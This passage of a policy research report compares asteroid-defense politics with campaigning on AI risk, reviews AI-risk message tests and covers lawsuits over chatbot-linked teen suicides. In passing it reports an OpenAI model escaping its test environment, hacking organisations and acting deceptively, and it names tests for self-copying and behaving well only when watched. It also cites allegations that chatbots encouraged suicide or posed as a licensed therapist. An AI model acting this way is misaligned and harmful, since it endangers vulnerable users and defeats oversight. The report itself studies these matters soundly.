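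NASA's annual spending on near-Earth objects rose from $4 million in 2009 to $20 million in response to Congress's orders, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG*. The budget then doubled to $40 million between 2013 and 2014. *NASA Asteroid Search Program Needs More Structure, Audit Finds*, a Space.com article, connects the doubling to a plan to capture a small asteroid for astronauts to visit, so some of the new money was for finding a destination rather than protecting anyone. The Chelyabinsk meteor doesn't explain the increase on its own, though it may have made the increase easier to defend in Congress.

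In August 2022 Congress acknowledged in another law that NASA had missed the 2020 deadline. The law required NASA to keep its planetary defense office open and continue work on NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope designed to find the remaining objects. It called for the telescope to be ready by March 2026, "or the earliest practicable date."

The following month, NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 meters wide that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened the orbit by about half an hour, which proved that people could change an asteroid's path. But the success brought in little new money. Two months later, limited funding forced NASA to revise its plans for NEO Surveyor. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), NEO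 Surveyor's expected cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. It was about 60 meters wide, big enough to devastate a city. In January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issued an alert because the chance of an impact in 2032 had passed 1 percent. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on February 18, then fell almost to zero within a week as astronomers calculated the orbit more precisely. Astronomers handled the alert much better than the 1998 scare, publishing the changing odds as new observations came in, but the alert led to no new law.

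Three months later the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47 percent, but Congress rejected the cuts in January 2026. The Planetary Society's *A new hope* (2026) lists the NEO Surveyor telescope among the missions Congress saved, and Artvoice's *Asteroids Aren’t New — But NASA’s Budget Crisis Is* (2026) puts the telescope's share of the budget at $300 million.

The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* estimates that astronomers have reached 43 percent of the 140-meter goal and would need another 30 years at the current rate. NEO Surveyor should reach the goal within 10 to 12 years of launch. JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date, and NASA (2026) was still preparing the spacecraft's sunshade in late October 2026. If the launch goes to plan, NASA will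 meet the goal between 2037 and 2039, at least 17 years late. NASA's inspector general expects planetary defense funding to drop significantly after 2027, with no further search or deflection mission planned.

### Did the public demand any of this?

In 2018, 62 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that monitoring asteroids and other objects that could hit Earth should be a top priority for NASA, one point fewer than said the same of monitoring the climate. In 2023 asteroids came first, at 60 percent, while only 12 percent gave top priority to sending astronauts to the Moon and 11 percent to sending them to Mars. But these polls asked people to compare asteroids with NASA's other work, not with health care or crime, so they don't measure how salient the issue is nationally.

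An earlier survey suggests that many people did not find the danger pressing. In late 1992 the psychologist Paul Slovic and a colleague gave 200 students a packet of news articles about impacts and asked them to rate 24 hazards. The students ranked asteroids 14th in risk to the public, above floods and air travel but below earthquakes and hurricanes. Only about a quarter had heard of the danger before. When told that scientists expect a civilization-threatening impact every 300,000 to 1,000,000 years, 38 percent agreed that no such asteroid would appear for thousands of years. They had mistaken an average interval for a schedule, although an impact is as likely next year as in any other year. The students supported a search but strongly opposed putting weapons in space, even to deflect an asteroid.

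Private fundraising had limited success. Chapman, two astronauts and an astrophysicist founded the B612 Foundation in 2002 to campaign for protection against asteroids. GiveWell (2013), a charity evaluator, reported that B612 was raising money to launch its own space telescope. Chelyabinsk had given the campaign very good publicity, but donations fell far short of the roughly $450 million needed, and B612 eventually abandoned the telescope.

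The closest thing to a mass campaign came in 2025, when the Planetary Society, an organization of space enthusiasts, brought supporters to Washington to lobby over NASA's budget. The Society credits them with saving the budget, though it has an interest in that explanation. The supporters were defending space science as a whole, so their success is weak evidence that fear of asteroids can mobilize people.

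The public therefore mostly consented to work that scientists and a few legislators wanted. A study of more ordinary disasters helps explain why this produced small budgets and missed deadlines. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared county-level presidential election results with federal disaster spending from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

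If voters treat asteroids as they treat storms and floods, a politician gains few votes by paying for a telescope and loses few by delaying it. Congress could pass the 2005 target with almost no risk of losing votes, and there is little sign that any politician lost votes when NASA missed it. But the sums were also small enough for legislators to approve without much public pressure.

### Which advantages would AI campaigners share?

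Asteroid campaigners could calculate the probability of an impact and point to a visible precedent. Their proposals cost little, nobody was to blame for the danger, and no industry had to change its behavior. AI campaigners are worse off in most of these respects.

The Moon's craters record how often asteroids hit, but there is no such record for AI. Someone could still apply Chapman and Morrison's formula to AI. If AI has a 5 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people this century, the expected toll averages 4 million deaths a year. If the chance is 0.01 percent, the average is 8,000. Those results differ by a factor of 500, while the highest and lowest estimates of the lifetime risk from asteroids differ by a factor of 20. Officials have no agreed way to choose between the two AI figures. More observations soon showed that 2024 YR4 would miss Earth, but no comparable measurement can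 settle whether a future AI system will escape human control.

A precedent for AI may be easier to find than this suggests, since the comet impact that prompted legislators to act on asteroids happened on Jupiter and had no victims. An AI system that got out of control in a test might have a similar effect. However, an AI company can argue that its system would behave differently outside the test, whereas the laws of physics are the same on Jupiter as on Earth. Legislators may also lose interest, as they did within about a year of the comet impact.

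Cost depends on what campaigners ask for. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in 1994 that the danger from asteroids was worth assessing partly because doing so was "so cheap." A government office that tests AI systems would also be cheap, at least compared with the AI industry's revenue, and campaigners could present it as a search for danger. Pausing the development of more powerful systems would cost far more. Asteroid advocates likewise had more success proposing telescopes to find asteroids than bombs to stop them.

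Having no one to blame probably helped asteroid campaigners in Congress, because no one had to defend themselves. It also fits Gamson's view that people rarely protest without a human target. Chapman came closest to an accusation when he warned that if an asteroid struck in the next few decades, it would be "our fault" for having done so little. AI campaigners can blame particular companies, which may bring them angrier supporters but also gives them determined opponents.

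The most important difference is that asteroid defense required no industry to give anything up. Aerospace engineers lobbied for it, and their employers could hope for contracts. The main resistance came from scientists who wanted the money for other research. AI companies, by contrast, can spend heavily to stop a strict law. Politicians who expect no reward for preparedness might still approve a testing office, but they would probably need strong pressure from voters to restrict a rich industry.

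Asteroid campaigners also had time to wait for that kind of quiet approval, because a ten-year delay carried only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of an impact by a mile-wide asteroid. Many AI campaigners think a catastrophe could come within ten or twenty years, which is less time than NASA will have needed to meet the target Congress set in 2005.

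## Message tests on AI risk

Campaigners who want voters to demand strict limits on AI companies need to know which messages work. Since late 2022, researchers and advocacy groups have shown people stories, articles, slogans and a talk about AI risk and measured their reactions. The results look contradictory. People who read or hear a warning about extinction usually become more worried, but people who compare it with other messages about AI tend to rank it last.

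### One victim or a statistic

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, by Tabi Ward and colleagues, describes an experiment that tested whether identified victims raise concern about AI. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons designed by AI. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

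Concern rose after every story, and it rose slightly more when the story had a single victim. Readers of the statistics ended with a concern score only 0.06 lower. On a scale with whole-number steps, that is the same difference as six in every hundred readers moving up one step. The pooled charity experiments also found only a tiny effect.

Ward and colleagues then asked why the single victims worked better. They used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through another factor and a part left over. Readers found the stories with one victim more vivid (one figure caption mistakenly reverses this, contradicting the analysis), and about 0.04 of the 0.06 effect passed through vividness. Almost none passed through how controllable the risk seemed. The remaining 0.02 was too small to distinguish from zero, so the researchers concluded that vividness fully explained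 the effect.

That conclusion is too strong. The leftover part is a third of the total, and the study's estimate of it is too imprecise to rule it out. Vividness also wasn't assigned at random, so readers may have called a story vivid because it had frightened them. When Jenni and Loewenstein varied vividness directly, it made no significant difference.

The most effective story was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. It was also the only hypothetical story; the others came from news reports. This suggests that an imagined victim can worry people at least as much as a real one, which should encourage AI campaigners, although a nerve agent may be more frightening than a biased camera whether or not the story is true. One poisoning is also easy to picture, while anyone telling a story about extinction has to explain how an AI system escapes control and defeats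 everyone who tries to stop it, and a skeptical reader can reject any of those steps.

### A contest among 18 messages

On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

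The study used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. People often rate everything highly when they rate messages one at a time, but MaxDiff forces them to choose.

Suppose ten people see the same four messages, and each picks the best and the worst. A simple score for each message is the number of people who picked it as best minus the number who picked it as worst, divided by ten.

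| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 4 | 1 | +0.3 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 0 | 5 | −0.5 |

MaxDiff scores always add up to zero, so some message has to score below average. The ten people would give the same answers whether all of them would write to a legislator after reading any one of the four messages or none of them would. MaxDiff can therefore show that people prefer one message to another, but not that either message would make them act.

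In the real test, messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk had the lowest average. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk doesn't work with any part of the general public, though it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, a small sample of what campaigners could write about it. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. The three messages on existential risk may not have been the best available.

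The result for jobs is less useful than it looks, because people may choose a message about jobs as the one most likely to make them act and then prepare for a new job instead of taking political action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own work with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain, much as the unemployed viewers in Iyengar and Kinder's experiments did.

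Trippenbach and his coauthors work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which are involved in AI campaigning or policy. They want regulation that covers catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. They admit that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. But they also promote a strategy of starting with everyday harms, and the test supports it.

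They also cite Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when hundreds of experts and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. That peak was tiny compared with the one for "AI suicide" in August 2025, after news coverage of a teenager's death. Searches for "AI regulation", previously close to zero, rose at the same time.

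The timing suggests that a death drew attention to regulation in a way that expert warnings had not. But people also search out of curiosity, and a journalist, a worried parent and an investor could all type the same words. People who worry about extinction may use other search terms, such as "will AI kill us." Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that searches are volatile and may not predict lasting mobilization.

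### Why did extinction come last?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weakness of extinction warnings.

Terror management theory seems to fit these results poorly. It holds that people who are reminded that they will die defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs, often by dismissing the reminder. That could explain why "everyone will die" would be a poor slogan, but messages about an attack with weapons of mass destruction, which could also kill the reader, did better than messages about extinction. The theory would also lead us to expect people to reject a direct warning, but in most tests their answers move toward it, at least for the first few minutes.

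A second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. If an AI system's abilities doubled every four months, they would be 64 times as great after two years. Someone who assumed that every four months would add only as much as the first four did would expect them to be seven times as great, and might find a forecast of sudden catastrophe absurd. This could explain why people doubt that the danger is close, but it can't easily explain the ranking, because a message can say that AI might kill everyone without mentioning growth rates. Teaching people the mathematics might not help, since the lesson Coleman and colleagues gave on a different calculation made extinction seem less likely.

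The last explanation is that extinction by AI has no connection to anything people have lived through. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, and Trippenbach and colleagues infer that they also engage with it more. This explanation fits the success of messages about jobs and children better than the other two do. Even so, messages about children came second among people without children. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about both children and jobs, though many of them must have retired. They may have been thinking of their grandchildren, but in that case a "personal" concern has to include worry about other people's futures.

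Disbelief is a simpler explanation. Someone who thinks AI will probably put people out of work but almost certainly won't kill everyone has a good reason to find the message about jobs more compelling, even if they are neither afraid of death nor bad at mathematics. Trippenbach and colleagues do not report whether people who thought catastrophe likely ranked the extinction messages higher. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that their three explanations apply to AI.

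### Warnings that raised concern

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to make existential risks better known, ran the earliest tests of direct warnings. In late 2022 it showed news articles or videos about extinction by AI to 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten groups of 50. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 percent to 20.3 percent.

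A follow-up in April 2023, *AI X-risk in the News*, tested seven news items on 350 Americans. Average concern rose after every item, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The smallest increases came from two Fox News items and the largest from *The Economist* and CNN. Items from outlets that participants trusted more tended to have larger effects, but the items also differed in length, content and speakers.

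Neither study had a control group that read about something else. People who answer a question, read an article on the subject and then see the same question again can guess what the researchers hope to find. The Observatory also counted people as more aware if they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction, but did not subtract those who ranked it lower. Some people change their answers at random, so this measure, unlike the average estimates, would show an increase even if the articles did nothing.

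The same weakness affects the survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), conducted at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who cowrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after.

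On average, those 89 people initially put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5 percent, assuming that AI companies faced little outside interference. Afterwards they put it at 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but only because people chose from wide bands of probability. Most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

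People who knew little about the subject changed the most. Nine of the 15 in that group raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey that gave AI experts short readings on safety, likewise found only a slight and uncertain increase in concern. A warning may work best on people who have never heard the argument, and that is true of far more voters than AI researchers.

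But the Harvard audience was very different from the average voter. Its members had chosen to attend an evening talk with an alarming title, and 93 percent already agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. They answered the second survey just after the talk, and the speaker, who believed the danger was extreme, also co-wrote the study.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied a less committed audience in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks," changes what people believe about it, and found that it made little or no difference. To check that a single reading could change anyone's views, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic and other severe harms from AI.

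The 97 people in the "Doomsday" analysis came to see AI's effect on society more negatively. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if the packet had changed their views as if it had not. They also lost confidence that testing could make AI safe, though the evidence for this change was weaker, at about 37 to 1.

The results were inconclusive on whether people became more worried about humans losing control of AI, the outcome closest to what campaigners want to measure. The questions about this differed before and after the packet, which makes a change harder to detect. Some evidence also suggested that the packet did not change how much responsibility people assigned to developers when AI caused harm. If so, a warning can make people gloomier about AI without giving them the human target that Gamson thinks protest needs.

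A small pilot study suggests that the choice of argument may not matter much. For *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short texts, and 79 percent said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks. A story about gradually losing control to AI scored highest, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. Twenty of the participants were friends and family. Wilson also asked people how much their views had changed instead of measuring them before and after, which makes polite answers more likely.

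### How a losing message can still work

These results are compatible because the tests made different comparisons. Suppose a campaign sends nothing to one group of 100 people, and two of them write to a legislator. Of 100 people who receive a warning about extinction, six write, and of 100 who receive a message about jobs, nine write. The extinction warning triples the number of people who write compared with no message, but it is less effective than the jobs message.

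The winning message might also produce letters about the wrong thing. If the nine people ask for retraining programs and the six ask for limits on dangerous AI systems, a campaign against catastrophe should prefer the six. MaxDiff compares only how compelling the messages are, so it cannot show what people would ask for.

In most of the before-and-after tests, the researchers paid people to finish an article or video, and Hou and colleagues excluded those who failed a reading test. Someone scrolling on a phone can stop at the headline. The tests therefore show how a warning affects people who take it in, and that effect may be much larger than the effect on everyone who comes across it.

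Even people who accept the warning may not give it priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on June 3, 2026, 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title of the poll's write-up, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), is harsh, since some of those voters may care but see nothing they can do. To gain politically, a campaign needs to persuade voters who already think extinction is likely to make AI one of their top issues.

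### Adding a real incident

Campaigners can use more than one theme. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which the consultancy Engagious tested a script that combined several. In July and August 2026, conservative and liberal men and women used dials to register their reactions as they listened. The script began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to catastrophe, and ended with proposed regulations.

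In the first round, the script argued that people should fear a catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed test environment, hacked other organizations, including the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they stopped treating catastrophe as conjecture.

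This supports the view that extinction warnings are weak because people don't believe them. Like the comet that hit Jupiter, the incident killed no one, but it made a forecast easier to believe. The evidence is thin, however. Engagious gives no scores, group sizes or sponsor. The second script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have helped.

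Participants in the first round supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for a crisis. Campaigners may therefore be able to win approval for some safety measures without first convincing people that AI could kill everyone. However, the focus group participants gave up nothing by approving the proposals, and they had just heard reasons to worry.

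### Counting actions instead of opinions

None of these tests counted letters, signatures or meeting attendance, and none checked whether the added concern lasted a month. Measuring opinions is a poor substitute for counting these actions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that earlier research found the messages that change attitudes most are not necessarily the ones that change behavior.

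Experiments on other causes show that researchers can measure whether people act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which people talked with a persuasive chatbot about real petitions, on subjects that included nuclear disarmament. In the first study, these people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group. A leaflet would probably have a smaller effect, because it can't answer each person's objections. But campaigners could test messages about AI risk in the same way, by having one group read about extinction, another about jobs and a third about something unrelated, then giving all three the same petition for limits on AI.

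Such a test should include a message about what a signature can achieve. In a donation experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of people persuaded to donate was 6 percentage points higher with a chatbot told to explain concretely what a gift would accomplish than with professional canvassers. The experiment compared a chatbot with people, so it can't show how much those explanations contributed. Still, Coleman and colleagues found that people doubt ordinary citizens can do much about extinction, and a more frightening warning will not remove that doubt.

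## Chatbot deaths as a route to wider concern

Messages about children did very well in Trippenbach and colleagues' test, and campaigners now have real cases to go with them. Since 2024, families have sued AI companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. These teenagers are identified victims whose parents can testify and lobby. But none of them died in anything like an AI catastrophe. Campaigners who hope the deaths will lead to laws to prevent such a catastrophe are relying on a bridge strategy, in which every step has to succeed.

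### Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to invented characters on the app Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the technology.

In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that she had filed the first American wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a suicide. She alleged that chatbots had sexually groomed her son and that one had falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She also said the app had no way to alert an adult when he wrote about suicide.

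Character.AI said it cared deeply about its users' safety. It asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the claims on that ground, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage," according to a news report hosted by Middle Tennessee State University. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbots' messages.

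A judge considering a motion to dismiss asks whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true, so Conway did not find that the chatbots had caused Sewell's death. No jury considered that question. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google settled with Garcia and with the plaintiffs in four other cases (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms were not public. By then Character.AI had stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

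Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. In August 2025, his parents sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They alleged that the company had put profit ahead of children's safety and sold a defective product without warning parents of dangers it knew about.

*ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter piece by the public defender Eliza Orlins, summarizes the complaint. According to the complaint, the chatbot brought up suicide about six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued.

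OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. In its formal answer, described in Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company noted that its terms of service forbid users to seek advice about suicide. It also said Adam had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the answer "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using the chatbot in the way the company had programmed it to act.

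The full chat logs are under seal, so outsiders can't check either account against them. Late in 2026, families suing OpenAI were still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

OpenAI's answer resembles the tobacco companies' argument that smokers had accepted the risks of smoking. It also made Adam's medical history and family life a matter of public argument, much as Montana tried to do with the young people who sued the state over climate change. Campaigners can use an identified victim's experience as evidence of harm, but the defendant can respond by blaming the victim.

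### More suits, and a mass shooting

Later cases have made it harder to dismiss the first two as isolated. They are still mostly allegations.

The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, sued OpenAI that October. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT led him over three months from Stoic philosophy toward nihilism, that 23 days before he died he asked it directly about ending his life, and that nobody warned them. Their suit was one of three that Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced on the same day. Focal News, a small local outlet, counts 33 coordinated suits against the company in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

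In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account for planning gun violence eight months earlier. The company closed the account but did not alert the police, and she opened another. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that seven families sued in April and that thirty more people who were at the school sued in September.

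The September suits allege that OpenAI's safety investigators recommended calling the police and that officials responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies this and says that Chris Lehane, the executive named in the suits, had no part in the original decision. It has asked the court to dismiss the April suits, arguing that a Canadian court should hear them.

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the accusations resemble ones that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled in August.

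Nobody knows how common such harm is. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 online survey responses from people who reported mental health harm linked to chatbots, or from their friends and relatives. Raters found descriptions of delusions in 102 responses, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the beliefs. Four responses described a suicide. Everyone surveyed had chosen to report a harm, so the survey can show what such harm looks like, but not how often it happens or whether the chatbot caused it.

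### What the families want

Garcia testified in September 2025 at a hearing chaired by Senator Josh Hawley, and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, spoke at the same hearing. Garcia made six requests of Congress. She wanted it to:

- protect the state laws that let people sue over harmful products
- ban chatbots from engaging children with romantic or sensual messages
- require age checks, safety testing and procedures for users in crisis
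- stop companies from withholding a child's data from parents as a trade secret
- make clear that the First Amendment is no defense for exploiting children
- keep investigating the industry

None of the six mentions a catastrophe. Safety testing and the right to sue could apply to other dangers, but the rest would do little or nothing to stop an AI system from escaping human control.

The same division runs through the laws and bills that legislators have written.

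| Law or bill | What it requires | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Companies that run companion chatbots must have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind minors that they are talking to software | Almost none |
| GUARD Act, a federal bill | Companies would have to check users' ages and keep minors off AI companions | Almost none |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Some, if the plans are good and the company follows them |
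| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill | Developers would have to put advanced systems through government testing, including for loss of control, before release | Potentially large, if the tests can detect the danger |

Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced both federal bills within weeks of the hearing, which shows that the same politicians can care about teenagers' deaths and loss of control. But they had already proposed licenses for advanced AI in 2023, before either boy died. California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic AI harms in 2024, before Garcia sued, though the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before the Raines sued. Legislators had started work on catastrophic risk before the best-known chatbot cases, although the deaths may have helped them win over colleagues since.

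The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that has also warned about larger dangers from AI, gave Garcia's legal team technical advice. Advising on one lawsuit is much less than running a joint campaign, though, and Garcia's requests suggest that the families set their own agenda.

The families and the catastrophe campaigners may also want different things from the companies. After the January 2026 settlement, the law center that represented the families praised Character.AI's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety, according to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*. The center said they would keep campaigning and work with the company. That is a reasonable result for parents who want safer chatbots, but people who think the industry is leading humanity toward extinction would probably not consider it a success.

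### Four steps from a death to a frontier law

A chatbot death can reduce catastrophic risk through public pressure only if several things happen in turn. The death has to attract attention, and people have to come away distrusting the company instead of blaming the teenager or the parents. Their distrust then has to become support for general oversight of AI. Finally, that oversight has to cover frontier systems, meaning the most advanced ones. If each step had an even chance of following from the one before, all four would happen only about 6 percent of the time. (The even chances are invented, but a chain of four steps is usually weaker than it feels to the people planning it.)

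Attention is the step with the best evidence. Google searches for "AI regulation" jumped in August 2025 after the news of Adam's death. People in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups repeatedly brought up Sewell and Adam as examples of the worst that AI could do. Trippenbach and colleagues explain this partly by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind.

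We don't have evidence that the attention lasts. In the June 2026 voter poll, ten months after the Raines sued, few people called AI a top issue. The deaths might have kept AI from ranking even lower, but they clearly hadn't made it a leading issue.

In Trippenbach and colleagues' survey of five countries, 42 percent of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they did. But the survey took place in June 2025, before the news of Adam's death, so his death can't have caused this distrust. Many respondents also complained about social media companies, which suggests that people carried over an older grievance. A poll that asked the same people about AI companies before and after a widely reported death would be much better evidence of whether such deaths cause distrust.

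The survey group that Trippenbach and colleagues call "World Guardians" tended to distrust AI developers, and 60 percent of its members thought there was too little regulation of AI. This is only a correlation. The group also worried more than average about climate change, so its members may favor regulation in general.

Two studies of other risks suggest that a personal story doesn't reliably change what people want the government to do. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. In one study, the story was about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the writer's daily life. Comparison groups read an expert's story on the same subject.

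Writing a personal story made both dangers feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and a gap of about 0.4 is noticeable but not huge. But writing a story raised support for the relevant policies by only 0.16 in the science study and by 0.54 in the satellite study. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive.

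That is mildly encouraging for AI campaigners, since few people have fixed opinions about how to test frontier systems. But in both studies the story and the policy concerned the same danger. Campaigners who use a bridge strategy tell people about a suicide and hope they will support protection against a different danger.

The strategy depends on whether the response to chatbot deaths also covers frontier systems, and Trippenbach and colleagues, who advocate the strategy, concede that "the answer is not automatic." They hope the deaths will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability, and protection for whistleblowers. Once a government has inspectors and the power to demand documents, it can use both against other dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, in which worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged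 into a single cause, though they call the comparison a heuristic and not a prediction.

The tests themselves would not transfer so easily. An inspector might check whether a chatbot is safe for a suicidal teenager by posing as one and seeing how it responds. A system that passes this test could still fail a test of whether it might escape human control, where the inspector has to look for signs that it can copy itself to other computers or that it behaves well only while somebody is watching.

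Chatbot rules usually apply to products that the public can use, but a dangerous system could do its damage inside the company before any release. Laws on chatbots and laws on frontier systems may also cover different companies, since a small firm can run a companion app without building a frontier system. A law written with Character.AI in mind could therefore miss the developers that catastrophe campaigners fear most.

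Officials could also copy the lawsuits against Meta, which are a more familiar model. If the state lawsuits resemble those, they may well end the same way, with a settlement about teenagers. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that politicians will stop at age limits, parental controls or symbolic bans, which could calm the public without building any capacity to inspect AI companies. This would repeat what happened after the test ban treaty, when the fallout stopped and the public lost interest in nuclear weapons.

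Campaigners could guard against this by choosing demands that also apply to frontier systems. The Habib family wants children's access to ChatGPT restricted until someone independent has verified that it is safe. The principle that a company must prove its product safe to an outsider before selling it would need very little change to cover frontier systems, unlike a requirement to remind teenagers to take breaks.

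### Does concern spread?

The bridge strategy relies on concern about one AI danger increasing concern about another. Many critics of extinction warnings have assumed the opposite, that people have a limited supply of worry and talk of extinction uses it up. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this distraction hypothesis in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short opening text. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how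 likely the outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

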